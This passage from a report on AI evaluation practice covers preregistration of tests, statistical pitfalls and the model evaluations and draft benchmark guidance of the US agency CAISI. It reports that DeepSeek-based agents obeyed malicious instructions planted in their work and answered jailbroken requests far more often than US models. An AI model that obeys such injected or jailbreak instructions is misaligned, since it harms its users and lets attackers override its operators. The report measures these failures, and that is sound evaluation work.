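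Phase 4 is data collection, starting with optional pilot tests, and phase 5 is analysis. The evaluator may change the plan in either phase if a pilot goes wrong or the data look odd, but must record what changed and why.

In phase 6, the evaluator draws conclusions and reviews how the work went. In step 6.4, the evaluator completes the registration by filing a final report alongside the original plan. The report follows the protocol's structure, includes materials such as prompts and marking schemes, and explains every deviation. Carro and colleagues regard deviations as perfectly acceptable if the evaluator can explain them clearly.

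PREP-Eval's six worked examples are weak evidence that the protocol works. Five reconstruct studies that other researchers had already finished, and the sixth is hypothetical. One of the five is an attempt to find prompts that would raise the share of false statements from the language model GPT-3 from about 30% to over 70%, and the original team never publicly registered a plan for it. The examples show that an evaluator can fill in the forms, but not that doing so changes anyone's behaviour. Carro and colleagues also leave open who would receive and manage the registrations.

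### A registered test of a coding agent

Suppose a software firm wants to know whether a coding agent, a model that edits and runs programs by itself, can fix most of the routine bugs in its products. It might register this plan:

| Choice | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can fix most routine bugs in the firm's Python software |
| Benchmark | 200 bugs that the firm's programmers fixed in the past three months, with the tests they wrote |
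| Rejected alternatives | SWE-bench Verified, because models may have seen the tasks in training; SWE-Bench Pro, because about 30% of its tasks are broken |
| Harness | One named version of the model, with a terminal but no internet access |
| Budget | One attempt per bug, costing up to $5 |
| Metric | Share of the 200 bugs for which the agent's fix passes every test |
| Threshold | 60% or more supports the claim |
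| Refuting result | Below 50% refutes the claim, and anything in between is inconclusive |

The gap between 50% and 60% accounts for luck. An agent that can fix exactly half of all such bugs would reach 60% on a random sample of 200 only about 0.3% of the time.

The agent fixes 105 of the 200 bugs, or 52.5%, which is inconclusive. The team then changes only the budget, giving the agent three attempts at each bug and counting a success if any of them passes. Suppose the agent always fixes 80 of the bugs, never fixes 70, and has an even chance on each attempt at the other 50. It will fix 105 on average with one attempt and about 124, or 62%, with three, so its score crosses the threshold even though the agent is no better than before.

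The firm could now truthfully report that the agent scored 62% with three attempts per bug, above the 60% threshold. Three attempts is a reasonable number, so a reader who hasn't seen the plan would have no reason to object. But the firm registered one attempt, and anyone who has read the plan will ask for the one-attempt score. PREP-Eval allows the firm to report the 62% if it discloses and explains the change. An honest report would give 52.5% as the planned result and 62% as an extra finding that needs a fresh test.

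This works only if the plan is precise. If the firm had registered "a reasonable budget", a reader couldn't tell that anything had changed. Comparing the plan with the report also can't expose a lie. If the team ran three attempts and reported one, the two would match, and only someone with access to the records of the runs could find out.

### Registering before the model exists

A plan is most convincing when the evaluator could not have seen the results before writing it. In a drug trial, the doctors register their plan before they treat the patients. An AI model is usually available already, so anyone can run a test in minutes and write the plan afterwards.

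*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way round this for research that uses models as tools. Scientists increasingly use language models to label data, for example by judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and then run statistics on the labels. A researcher who dislikes the result can keep rewording the prompt until the numbers support the desired conclusion, which is a form of p-hacking. If each of 11 set-ups had an independent 5% chance of giving a false positive, there would be a 43% chance of at least one.

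Under PREP-Eval, the researcher settles the whole procedure using current models, then registers it with a rule for deciding which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released after registration counts, so nobody can tune the prompt to that model beforehand.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with nothing to find. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the true share of AI reviews should be zero, and the researchers counted a share of 3% or more as a false result. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Neither day was lower on average, so the researchers counted it as a false result if models picked the second day in 53% or more of the pairs.

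The researchers first tested 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers and the number of items per request. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026. xAI's Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model to appear afterwards, served as the confirmatory test. They then tested five later models.

| Test | False results on one model | Failed to carry over to the next |
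|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Confirmatory test on Grok 4.20 (included above) | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Some of the failures were large. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it read them ten at a time, and the next model labelled none. Even a researcher who chose the most promising configuration to register would have failed at least 60% of the time. The protocol also detected real effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model did.

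Thomas and colleagues observed that 73% of false results on the food diaries failed to recur on the next model, which is close to what chance would produce. A hundred coin tosses give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so if the models had been tossing coins, about 69% of the false results would have failed to recur. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two results in their table reached it, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the false results may therefore have been due to luck, not to prompts that happened to suit one model. The protocol would have stopped them either way, but the study doesn't show how well it works against determined tuning.

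Waiting for a newer model wouldn't be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result under at least one configuration, and a researcher who was free to search could have found it. Thomas and colleagues also had to disclose a small departure from their plan. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 shortly before they registered, and they included it among the earlier models although it wasn't on the registered list. This didn't affect the choice of Grok 4.20 for the confirmatory test, and the disclosure lets readers check that.

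Evaluations *of* models could use the same idea. An independent evaluator could register its tasks, harness, scoring rule and threshold, then apply them to the next model that a named developer releases. The rule for which models qualify would itself stop the evaluator from skipping a model with an awkward score. The closest match to the original idea is an evaluation in which a model marks the answers, since the evaluator could register the marking instructions and then use the next qualifying model as the judge.

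The protection is weaker when the evaluator is the developer, which has its own model well before the public does, so the release date can't prove that it hadn't already run the test. Fixing the harness in advance also has a drawback. A harness that suits today's models may make the next one look weaker than it is, which would be a serious mistake in a test for dangerous abilities. The evaluator could first report the result under the registered harness, then make a separate, labelled attempt to get the best performance. The failure rates of about 73% don't apply to capability benchmark scores, because they come from two binary labelling tasks.

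### What happened in medicine and psychology

Evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure by which a trial mainly judges a treatment. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

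Kaplan and Irvin think registration stopped researchers from measuring many outcomes and then presenting the most favourable one as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related outcome other than the primary one improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, those trials could have reported a success.

The study can't prove that registration caused the change. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations. For example, the share of trials that compared a drug with a placebo hardly changed. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the supply of effective ones may also have dwindled. The timing also weakens the case, because the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, after 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding. Their researchers may well have registered before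 seeing the results, but they can't have registered on that site before the work began.

Psychologists turned to pre-registration after a crisis in their own field. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that when a large project repeated published psychology studies in 2015, only 36% of the repeats found statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. Some journals now offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. Vaccaro cites a 2021 paper by Scheel and colleagues, which compared these reports with ordinary psychology articles, as part of the early evidence that pre-registered studies find smaller effects and more null results. This pattern would appear if registration curbs selective reporting, but also if psychologists used registered reports mainly for hypotheses they doubted.

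Registration also does little good if nobody reads the plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol or registry entry, and counted a change as correct if the article declared it. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial.

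Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The five journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. All five had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes. Medicine therefore had public plans, a clear rule and editors with the power to enforce it, yet most misreported trials went uncorrected. Checking was also slow, taking between one and seven hours per trial.

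Many medical researchers did not register their trials. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of studies covering 5,144 trials, estimated that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. AI evaluators will probably adopt registration more slowly, since most are under no legal duty or journal policy to register.

### Objections and replies

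Horton and colleagues, who pioneered the use of language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments, argued in 2023 that pre-registration has little point when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds" and a sceptic can run it again. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because cheap experiments let a researcher try hundreds of versions and report one. To illustrate the danger, she used language models to simulate anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

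Vaccaro points out that publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it lets others repeat only the version the researcher chose to publish. But the low cost of running tests also lets an evaluator register a whole set of prompts, models and settings, run them all, and report the full range of results. For most benchmark tests, this would be better than registering one configuration, and it answers the complaint that any single registered set-up is arbitrary.

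A more serious objection is that an evaluator can run the test in secret and then "register" the version that worked. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, and to confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. A dishonest researcher can lie about both, though lying in a dated public record is riskier than saying nothing. Carro and colleagues suggest making the plan public so that reviewers can ask for changes before the test. If a reviewer had the software firm replace 20 of its bugs, a score from a secret run would no longer match the plan. Better still, an outside body can keep the tasks until the plan is in place, as Epoch AI does with the FrontierMath problems it withholds from OpenAI, so that even a dishonest developer can't run the test early.

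Researchers can also get around the rules by registering many plans and revealing only the one that succeeds. Thomas and colleagues note that the registration website AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and that another, OSF, makes every plan public after a delay. An organisation could avoid both measures by spreading its plans across several private repositories.

Some researchers worry that fixed plans discourage exploration, since people often discover surprising model behaviour by accident. Carro et al. and Vaccaro reply that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. That answer is mostly right, but registration matters more for some claims than for others. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, the model can do it, however many unplanned attempts came first. Registration matters much more for claims about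 how often a model does something, and most of all for claims that it can't do something, because a tester who wants to find nothing can always stop early or choose weak prompts.

The pace of AI development can also make it hard to fix choices in advance. McCaslin and colleagues describe safety teams working under intense time pressure because developers write model reports to commercial schedules. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that PREP-Eval is unsuited to very short deadlines or to routine tests whose methods are already well understood. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite research in which scientists said that pre-registration made their work more stressful and their projects longer, though they recommended it overall.

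But speed is a weaker excuse for not registering a plan than it seems. A developer that tests every new model for the same dangers can reuse one registered plan, changing only the model's name and whatever else it declares. Even under the next-model protocol, which requires researchers to wait, the median wait between August 2025 and May 2026 would have been about ten days. Vaccaro's template also lets researchers register decisions in stages. For example, they might commit to using harder questions if a pilot model gets more than 90% right. They could then adapt to a stronger model without inventing the rule after seeing its score.

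### Time stamps and actual use

Few AI organisations appear to register their evaluations publicly. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in 2024 that it used pre-registration to speed up its work while maintaining quality, but gave few details of how. This suggests that the institute found that planning ahead saved time, but outsiders can't tell from the statement who sees its plans or how often its staff depart from them.

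Academic AI researchers have tried pre-registration on a small scale. The NeurIPS conference held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams reported in 2025 that AI conferences and journals didn't require pre-registration. STREAM asks developers to disclose whether they registered in advance what would change their conclusions, so a developer can comply by admitting that it registered nothing.

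*Evaluation Cards*, the public tool for gathering test results, leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. Reuel and colleagues include pre-registration in their list of what a good evaluation report should cover, but their tool collects only what evaluators are likely to publish.

PRML is a proposed system that its developer described in a funding request on Manifund. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string. The evaluator writes nine items about the planned test into a file, computes the string, and sends it to an independent authority that certifies the time. After the test, the evaluator releases the file, and anyone can recompute the string to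 confirm that the plan hasn't changed since then.

This would suit tests for dangerous abilities, because the evaluator can prove that a threshold was set before the results without revealing the plan beforehand. In the coding example, an outsider could confirm that "one attempt per bug" was in the file before the firm had any results. But the firm could time-stamp ten files with thresholds from 50% to 95% and release only the convenient one, unless it had to list every file it had stamped. PRML also cannot yet tie a plan to the records of the test that followed. The developer calls this the main technical gap and claims only that the system shows whether the plan or the results came first.

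In August 2026, PRML's developer put adoption at close to zero and had no paying customers. One assurance firm objected that its own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may be true, but customers have to take the firm's word for it. The developer has promised to stop seeking money for the project unless someone requires or pays for PRML by 1 February 2027. An earlier version of the appeal gave a different date and condition, and the developer corrected both openly on the page, as PREP-Eval would require of an evaluator that departs from its plan.

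A more basic problem may be that many evaluators never publish a threshold. The same developer read 29 case studies from a Singaporean scheme for testing AI products, which asks participants to publish the standard for passing. Only three let a reader work out how the evaluator had reached its decision. The developer has an interest in finding such gaps, but a time stamp would add nothing where no threshold was stated.

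### A bad plan can still be first

A registration shows that an evaluator made a choice before seeing the result, but not that the choice was good. If OpenAI had registered a plan to use SWE-Bench Pro and followed it exactly, the benchmark would still have contained the broken tasks. A registered metric can also be the wrong one. The software firm plans to count fixes that pass its tests, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many fixes that passed tests.

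Sticking to the plan can even make the result less accurate. Suppose the firm's programmers look at the 70 bugs that the agent never fixed and find that 60 of them have tests that reject correct solutions. Without those 60, the agent's one-attempt score is 105 out of 140, or 75%, well above the threshold. The original 52.5% understated the agent's ability, and the firm ought to correct it.

This correction looks much like the switch to three attempts to a reader comparing the documents. In both cases the firm saw a disappointing score, changed one item and ended up above 60%. The reasons differ, and the reader has to examine the rejected solutions to judge them. The correction is also biased in a subtler way, because the programmers looked for faults only among the bugs that the agent had failed to fix. They did not look for tests that were too lenient, which would have raised its score.

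The firm could have avoided much of this by registering a rule for faulty tasks. Under that rule, two engineers who didn't know the agent's results would check all 200 bugs, remove any whose tests were too strict or too lenient, and publish the score with and without them. But the firm would have had to suspect in advance that its tests might be wrong to write such a rule.

Outsiders may be better placed to suspect that a measure is bad. Reviewers of a registered report can point out a bad measure while the researchers can still replace it, and AI evaluators have the same opportunity to correct their measures if they publish the plan from PREP-Eval's step 3.2. However, the protocol doesn't require anyone to read the plan, or require the evaluator to respond to those who do.

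## The US standards agency: government evaluations and public comment on methods

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, published a draft guide to benchmark testing and invited criticism from anyone by a set deadline. The guide came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, unrelated to the nonprofit CAIS). CAISI also tests models itself, so it makes the same kinds of choices that it advises other evaluators to explain.

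### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI's tasks also included assessing "adversary AI systems", their adoption and "malign foreign influence". The White House had therefore decided part of what CAISI would judge before CAISI chose any benchmarks.

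CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

| Criterion | Finding |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks |
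| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work |
| Jailbreaking (wording a request to get round a model's refusals) | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the US models answered 8% |
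| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January |

CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's V3.1 with that of one model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. NIST summarized the result more broadly, saying that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models". Choosing a cheap model of similar ability is reasonable, because a customer would do the same, but the result doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper.

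The political test is also hard to interpret. Four times as many narratives could mean rates of 80% and 20%, or 2% and 0.5%. A customer who needs reliable answers about China has good reason to care about the result. But CAISI counted only the CCP's narratives. A model that repeated another government's claims would have passed, so the test can't show which country's models are less politically biased overall.

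Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A supporter quoted by Axios said the report "confirms what people have long warned". The benchmark results support the finding that DeepSeek was behind, and the gap in jailbreaking is too large to be explained by a quirk of the test harness. But the benchmarks did not measure whether a country should rely on foreign AI, which is a policy question. Lutnick's comments also give sceptics a reason to suspect that CAISI's superiors wanted this result, even if its staff did the work fairly.

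### How CAISI's methods changed

CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. This time it published rates for the political test, which are more informative than a ratio. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had added questions since September and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

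NIST called Kimi "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. Kimi scored about 14 points higher on one cybersecurity benchmark, the same on the other, and about seven points higher on both mathematics tests. Another evaluator could have used a stronger word than "modest" for the same figures.

A larger change came with DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) combines the benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, the approach behind Epoch AI's index. CAISI's version gives the probability that model *i* solves task *j* as

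*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. Epoch AI's formula also has a slope for each benchmark, which acts as a weight. CAISI leaves out the slope and sets weights directly, giving each of five domains an equal share and dividing that share equally among the domain's benchmarks. On the published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance.

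CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results put it level with models that were only two months old. The two organisations chose different benchmarks, and CAISI's weights also mattered. V4 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but 14 to 17 points lower on a cybersecurity test, on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and on PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in another language. Opus leads by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine published scores, and by 7.7 points when the five domains have equal weight, mainly because ARC-AGI-2 then counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. CAISI's statistical model doesn't average scores, so the weights may have affected its estimate differently. They are still easy to defend, because without them the mathematics tests, which are school-level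 contests that most leading models have nearly mastered, would make up a third of the total.

The cost comparison favoured DeepSeek's V4 this time. CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures exclude money spent on failed attempts.

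An evaluator could make GPT-5.4 mini look cheaper than V4 by choosing tasks with long documents, or make V4 look cheaper by choosing tasks with long answers. V4 cost $1.74 per million new input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. If both models read 100,000 new tokens and wrote 20,000, V4 would cost about 24 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 17. If they read 20,000 and wrote 100,000, V4 would cost about 38 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 47.

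NIST states that CAISI "pre-committed" to its benchmarks and didn't select them by their results. That is the right practice, but NIST doesn't link to a dated plan, so readers have to trust it. By the next report, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI may have had good reasons for the change, but the report doesn't give them. The date on a report can't replace registering the plan in advance either, since this report is dated 8 July but gives the market value of Z.ai, the Chinese developer, as of 17 July.

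CAISI seems to have tried to be fair to GLM-5.2. For the mathematics tests it used Z.ai's prompt, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower, and it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that publicly available hijacking attacks never worked on it. Neither this report nor the one on V4 includes a political test.

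In its comparison of safeguards, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, because someone who downloads the model would run it that way. The comparison is realistic about what a user could get from each, but it doesn't measure how well the developers trained the models themselves to refuse. Rankings of models and services have the same problem.

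### What NIST AI 800-2 asks of evaluators

CAISI released its draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide is voluntary and covers automated benchmark tests, in which software or another model marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says it is mainly for technical staff at developers, at organisations that use AI and at outside evaluators. Smith (2026) summarises its main requests in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

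| Stage | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Objectives | State the ability to be measured and how people will use the results |
| Choice of benchmark | Record what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the ability directly or only something related |
| Running the test | Make comparisons between models fair, reflect real use, control costs and guard against cheating |
| Reporting | Give margins of error and don't claim more than the test supports |

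The draft pays special attention to internet access, because a model that can search the web may find the answers. It also recommends considering publishing results for individual questions, and describes publishing transcripts of the model's work as an emerging practice. An evaluator who followed all this would have to explain most of their choices, from criterion to wording. CAISI's 2026 reports do much of this, giving margins of error, describing the harness and using words such as "probably" that did not appear in Lutnick's 2025 summary.

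### Who commented and what happened

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, although the emails might be subject to public disclosure. Outsiders can therefore read only the comments that their writers chose to post. NIST had been more open with its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), which said submissions would become part of the public record.

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups argued in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the most important decisions come at the start, when an evaluator defines what to measure. The alliance had applied the draft guidance to language models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, which means directing buyers to certain areas because of their race. It warned that a well-run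 evaluation could still miss the harms that matter most. The groups wanted evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for discrimination and report results for each protected group. They also asked NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation reveals harm.

In the alliance's trial, staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance also warned that an evaluation can stop working when a company withdraws the model that scores the answers.

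The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) focused more on how people use results. It pointed out that insurers and certifiers may rely on evaluations without understanding confidence intervals, and asked for guidance on when to repeat a test after a developer updates its model.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the most technical objection. Researchers there had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective and to have evaluators run each task several times.

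Suppose two agents each solve 70 of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 70, while agent B has a 70% chance on every task. A single run can't distinguish them. Over five runs, A will solve its 70 tasks every time, but B will solve only about 17 tasks all five times, since 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. An office could give A the tasks it can do and leave the rest to people, but it would have to check everything B did.

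The Princeton researchers asked NIST to add reliability to the draft's four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (whether results carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted the suggestion. In July 2026, an international group published guidance based partly on the draft. The guidance kept three of the principles and gave performance optimisation its own section, but did not add reliability to the list. It does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to other works on the subject, including the Princeton researchers' paper.

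Their argument had therefore reached a reading list four months after they submitted it. The paper was already public, so its listing may have had nothing to do with their comment. CAISI could settle this by publishing a table of all the comments, including those it rejected, with its response to each.

### The international guidance

The group behind the July guidance began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is meant for outside evaluators, who often have little money and use tests that other people built.

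The network separates how a model produces an answer from how an evaluator marks it. Marking should be the same for every model. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. Evaluators who adjust the prompts should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. They should also check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. The network warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of the ability they care about.

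Interpreting results is the stage that matters most for accountability, but the network's guidance doesn't cover it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). NIST's draft, by contrast, has a section on analysing and reporting results.

The network reviewed its methods mainly through meetings. CAISI hosted members, companies and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts and that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. The network published a list of practices and open questions in February. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met again in Seoul in July, with industry leaders and civil society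 organisations present, as the guidance was completed. Neither account mentions an open call for comments. Meetings let experts settle details quickly, but groups that aren't invited, such as a housing charity, can't object to what the experts leave out.

### Public tests leak and secret tests hide mistakes

Reviewers can criticise a method without seeing the test questions, but they can't check the answers for errors. If the evaluator publishes the questions, however, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident.

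*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) illustrates each danger with GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. When researchers wrote a new set of problems to match it, some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%, which suggests that they had learned the public problems or very similar ones. Other researchers corrected the errors in GSM8k. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of mistakes on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. The errors had hidden this difference, and outsiders could fix them because the problems were public.

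CAISI keeps the PortBench benchmark secret. The agency's finding that DeepSeek and Z.ai overstated their models' abilities rests partly on PortBench, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Secrecy makes it less likely that any model was trained on the tasks, but it also prevents Z.ai from checking them for faults. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July report included only a short one.

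NIST has since started a larger programme of secret tests, called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported its launch on 27 July. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not CAISI, runs the programme. Researchers can contribute unpublished data and tasks, and NIST will test leading models on them. Developers can also submit models and see how they compare with others under the same scoring. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme begins with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

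Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. NIST cautions that the first few datasets can't predict how well a model will do in general, and that publishing a score isn't government approval.

Keeping the data from developers is also difficult. A commercial model usually runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, so an evaluator has to send the questions there to get answers. NIST intends to keep the data out of training, but after the questions are sent, that depends partly on the company. Evaluators can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running the models themselves. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, but it used online services to reach the American models.

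### What evaluators can publish about a secret test

Cruz and Aji propose keeping the test secret only until it is over. The organisers would publish the rules in advance, but not the tasks or the kinds of task to expect. They would also publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, the kind of fingerprint used in PRML. Developers would commit to a version of their model before the organisers ran every entry on the same harness. The organisers would then release the tasks and the scoring code. If they found a scoring bug during the event, they would disclose it, fix it and rerun every model.

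This would stop developers from picking the best of many attempts, and critics would eventually see everything. But it would use up a whole test each time, and good tasks are expensive. It also doesn't suit tests for dangerous abilities, because releasing questions about weapons could help an attacker. UK AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for sharing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding such data.

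An evaluator that has to keep its questions secret could still publish a good deal.

| What it publishes | What critics can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How it chose the questions and how many it rejected | Whether the test covers the ability, and whether the evaluator kept only questions that models got wrong | Whether staff followed the rule |
| The error rate in a random sample checked by outside experts | How far wrong answers could distort the scores | Which answers are wrong |
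| Signed reports by reviewers who saw the questions | The reviewers' expertise, interests and objections | The questions they objected to |
| A hash of the questions, made before testing | Whether anyone changed the questions, once they are released or an auditor sees them | Whether the questions are any good |
| Old questions that it no longer uses | The quality of past questions and marking | Whether the current ones are similar |

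The error rate is probably the most useful item, and even a small sample helps to estimate it. Suppose outside experts check 100 questions drawn at random from 1,000. If they find no errors, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3%. If they find eight, it is probably between 4% and 15%. Even with a range that wide, readers could see that a two-point lead may mean little. An evaluator could publish this figure without revealing any questions.

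The experts would need to be independent of the companies tested. Cruz and Aji would bar people who write tasks from entering models in the same round, unless strict barriers kept them away from the sealed tasks. NIST should apply the same principle to the people who supply its data. CAISI already relies on partners with commercial interests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the centre. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

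### To whom a government evaluator answers

CAISI's political superiors have the most power over it, because they can change its leaders and its tasks. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, and the agency had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An elected government is entitled to direct its agencies, and some findings about dangerous abilities should stay secret. But CAISI's political superiors have an interest in whether American models look better than Chinese ones. If CAISI reports only to them, outsiders can't tell whether that interest affects its results.

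In June a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect. Congress could also use it to require the centre to publish its evaluations, except for dangerous details, and to reply in writing to public comments.

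Courts have little role at present. US agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they make binding rules, and a court can overturn a rule if the agency doesn't. NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance, so the civil rights groups and the Princeton researchers have no similar way to make NIST respond to their comments.

The companies that CAISI tests have unequal influence. CAISI is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. To measure what American models could do at their best, it used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off and aren't available to the public. It depends on the developers' goodwill for this access because it can't fine them, unlike the European Commission, which can do so under the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek and Z.ai lack this leverage because CAISI can download their models without asking. They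 can dispute its findings in public, but CAISI has no obvious reason to respond.

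## METR inside Anthropic: an outside assessment with redacted evidence

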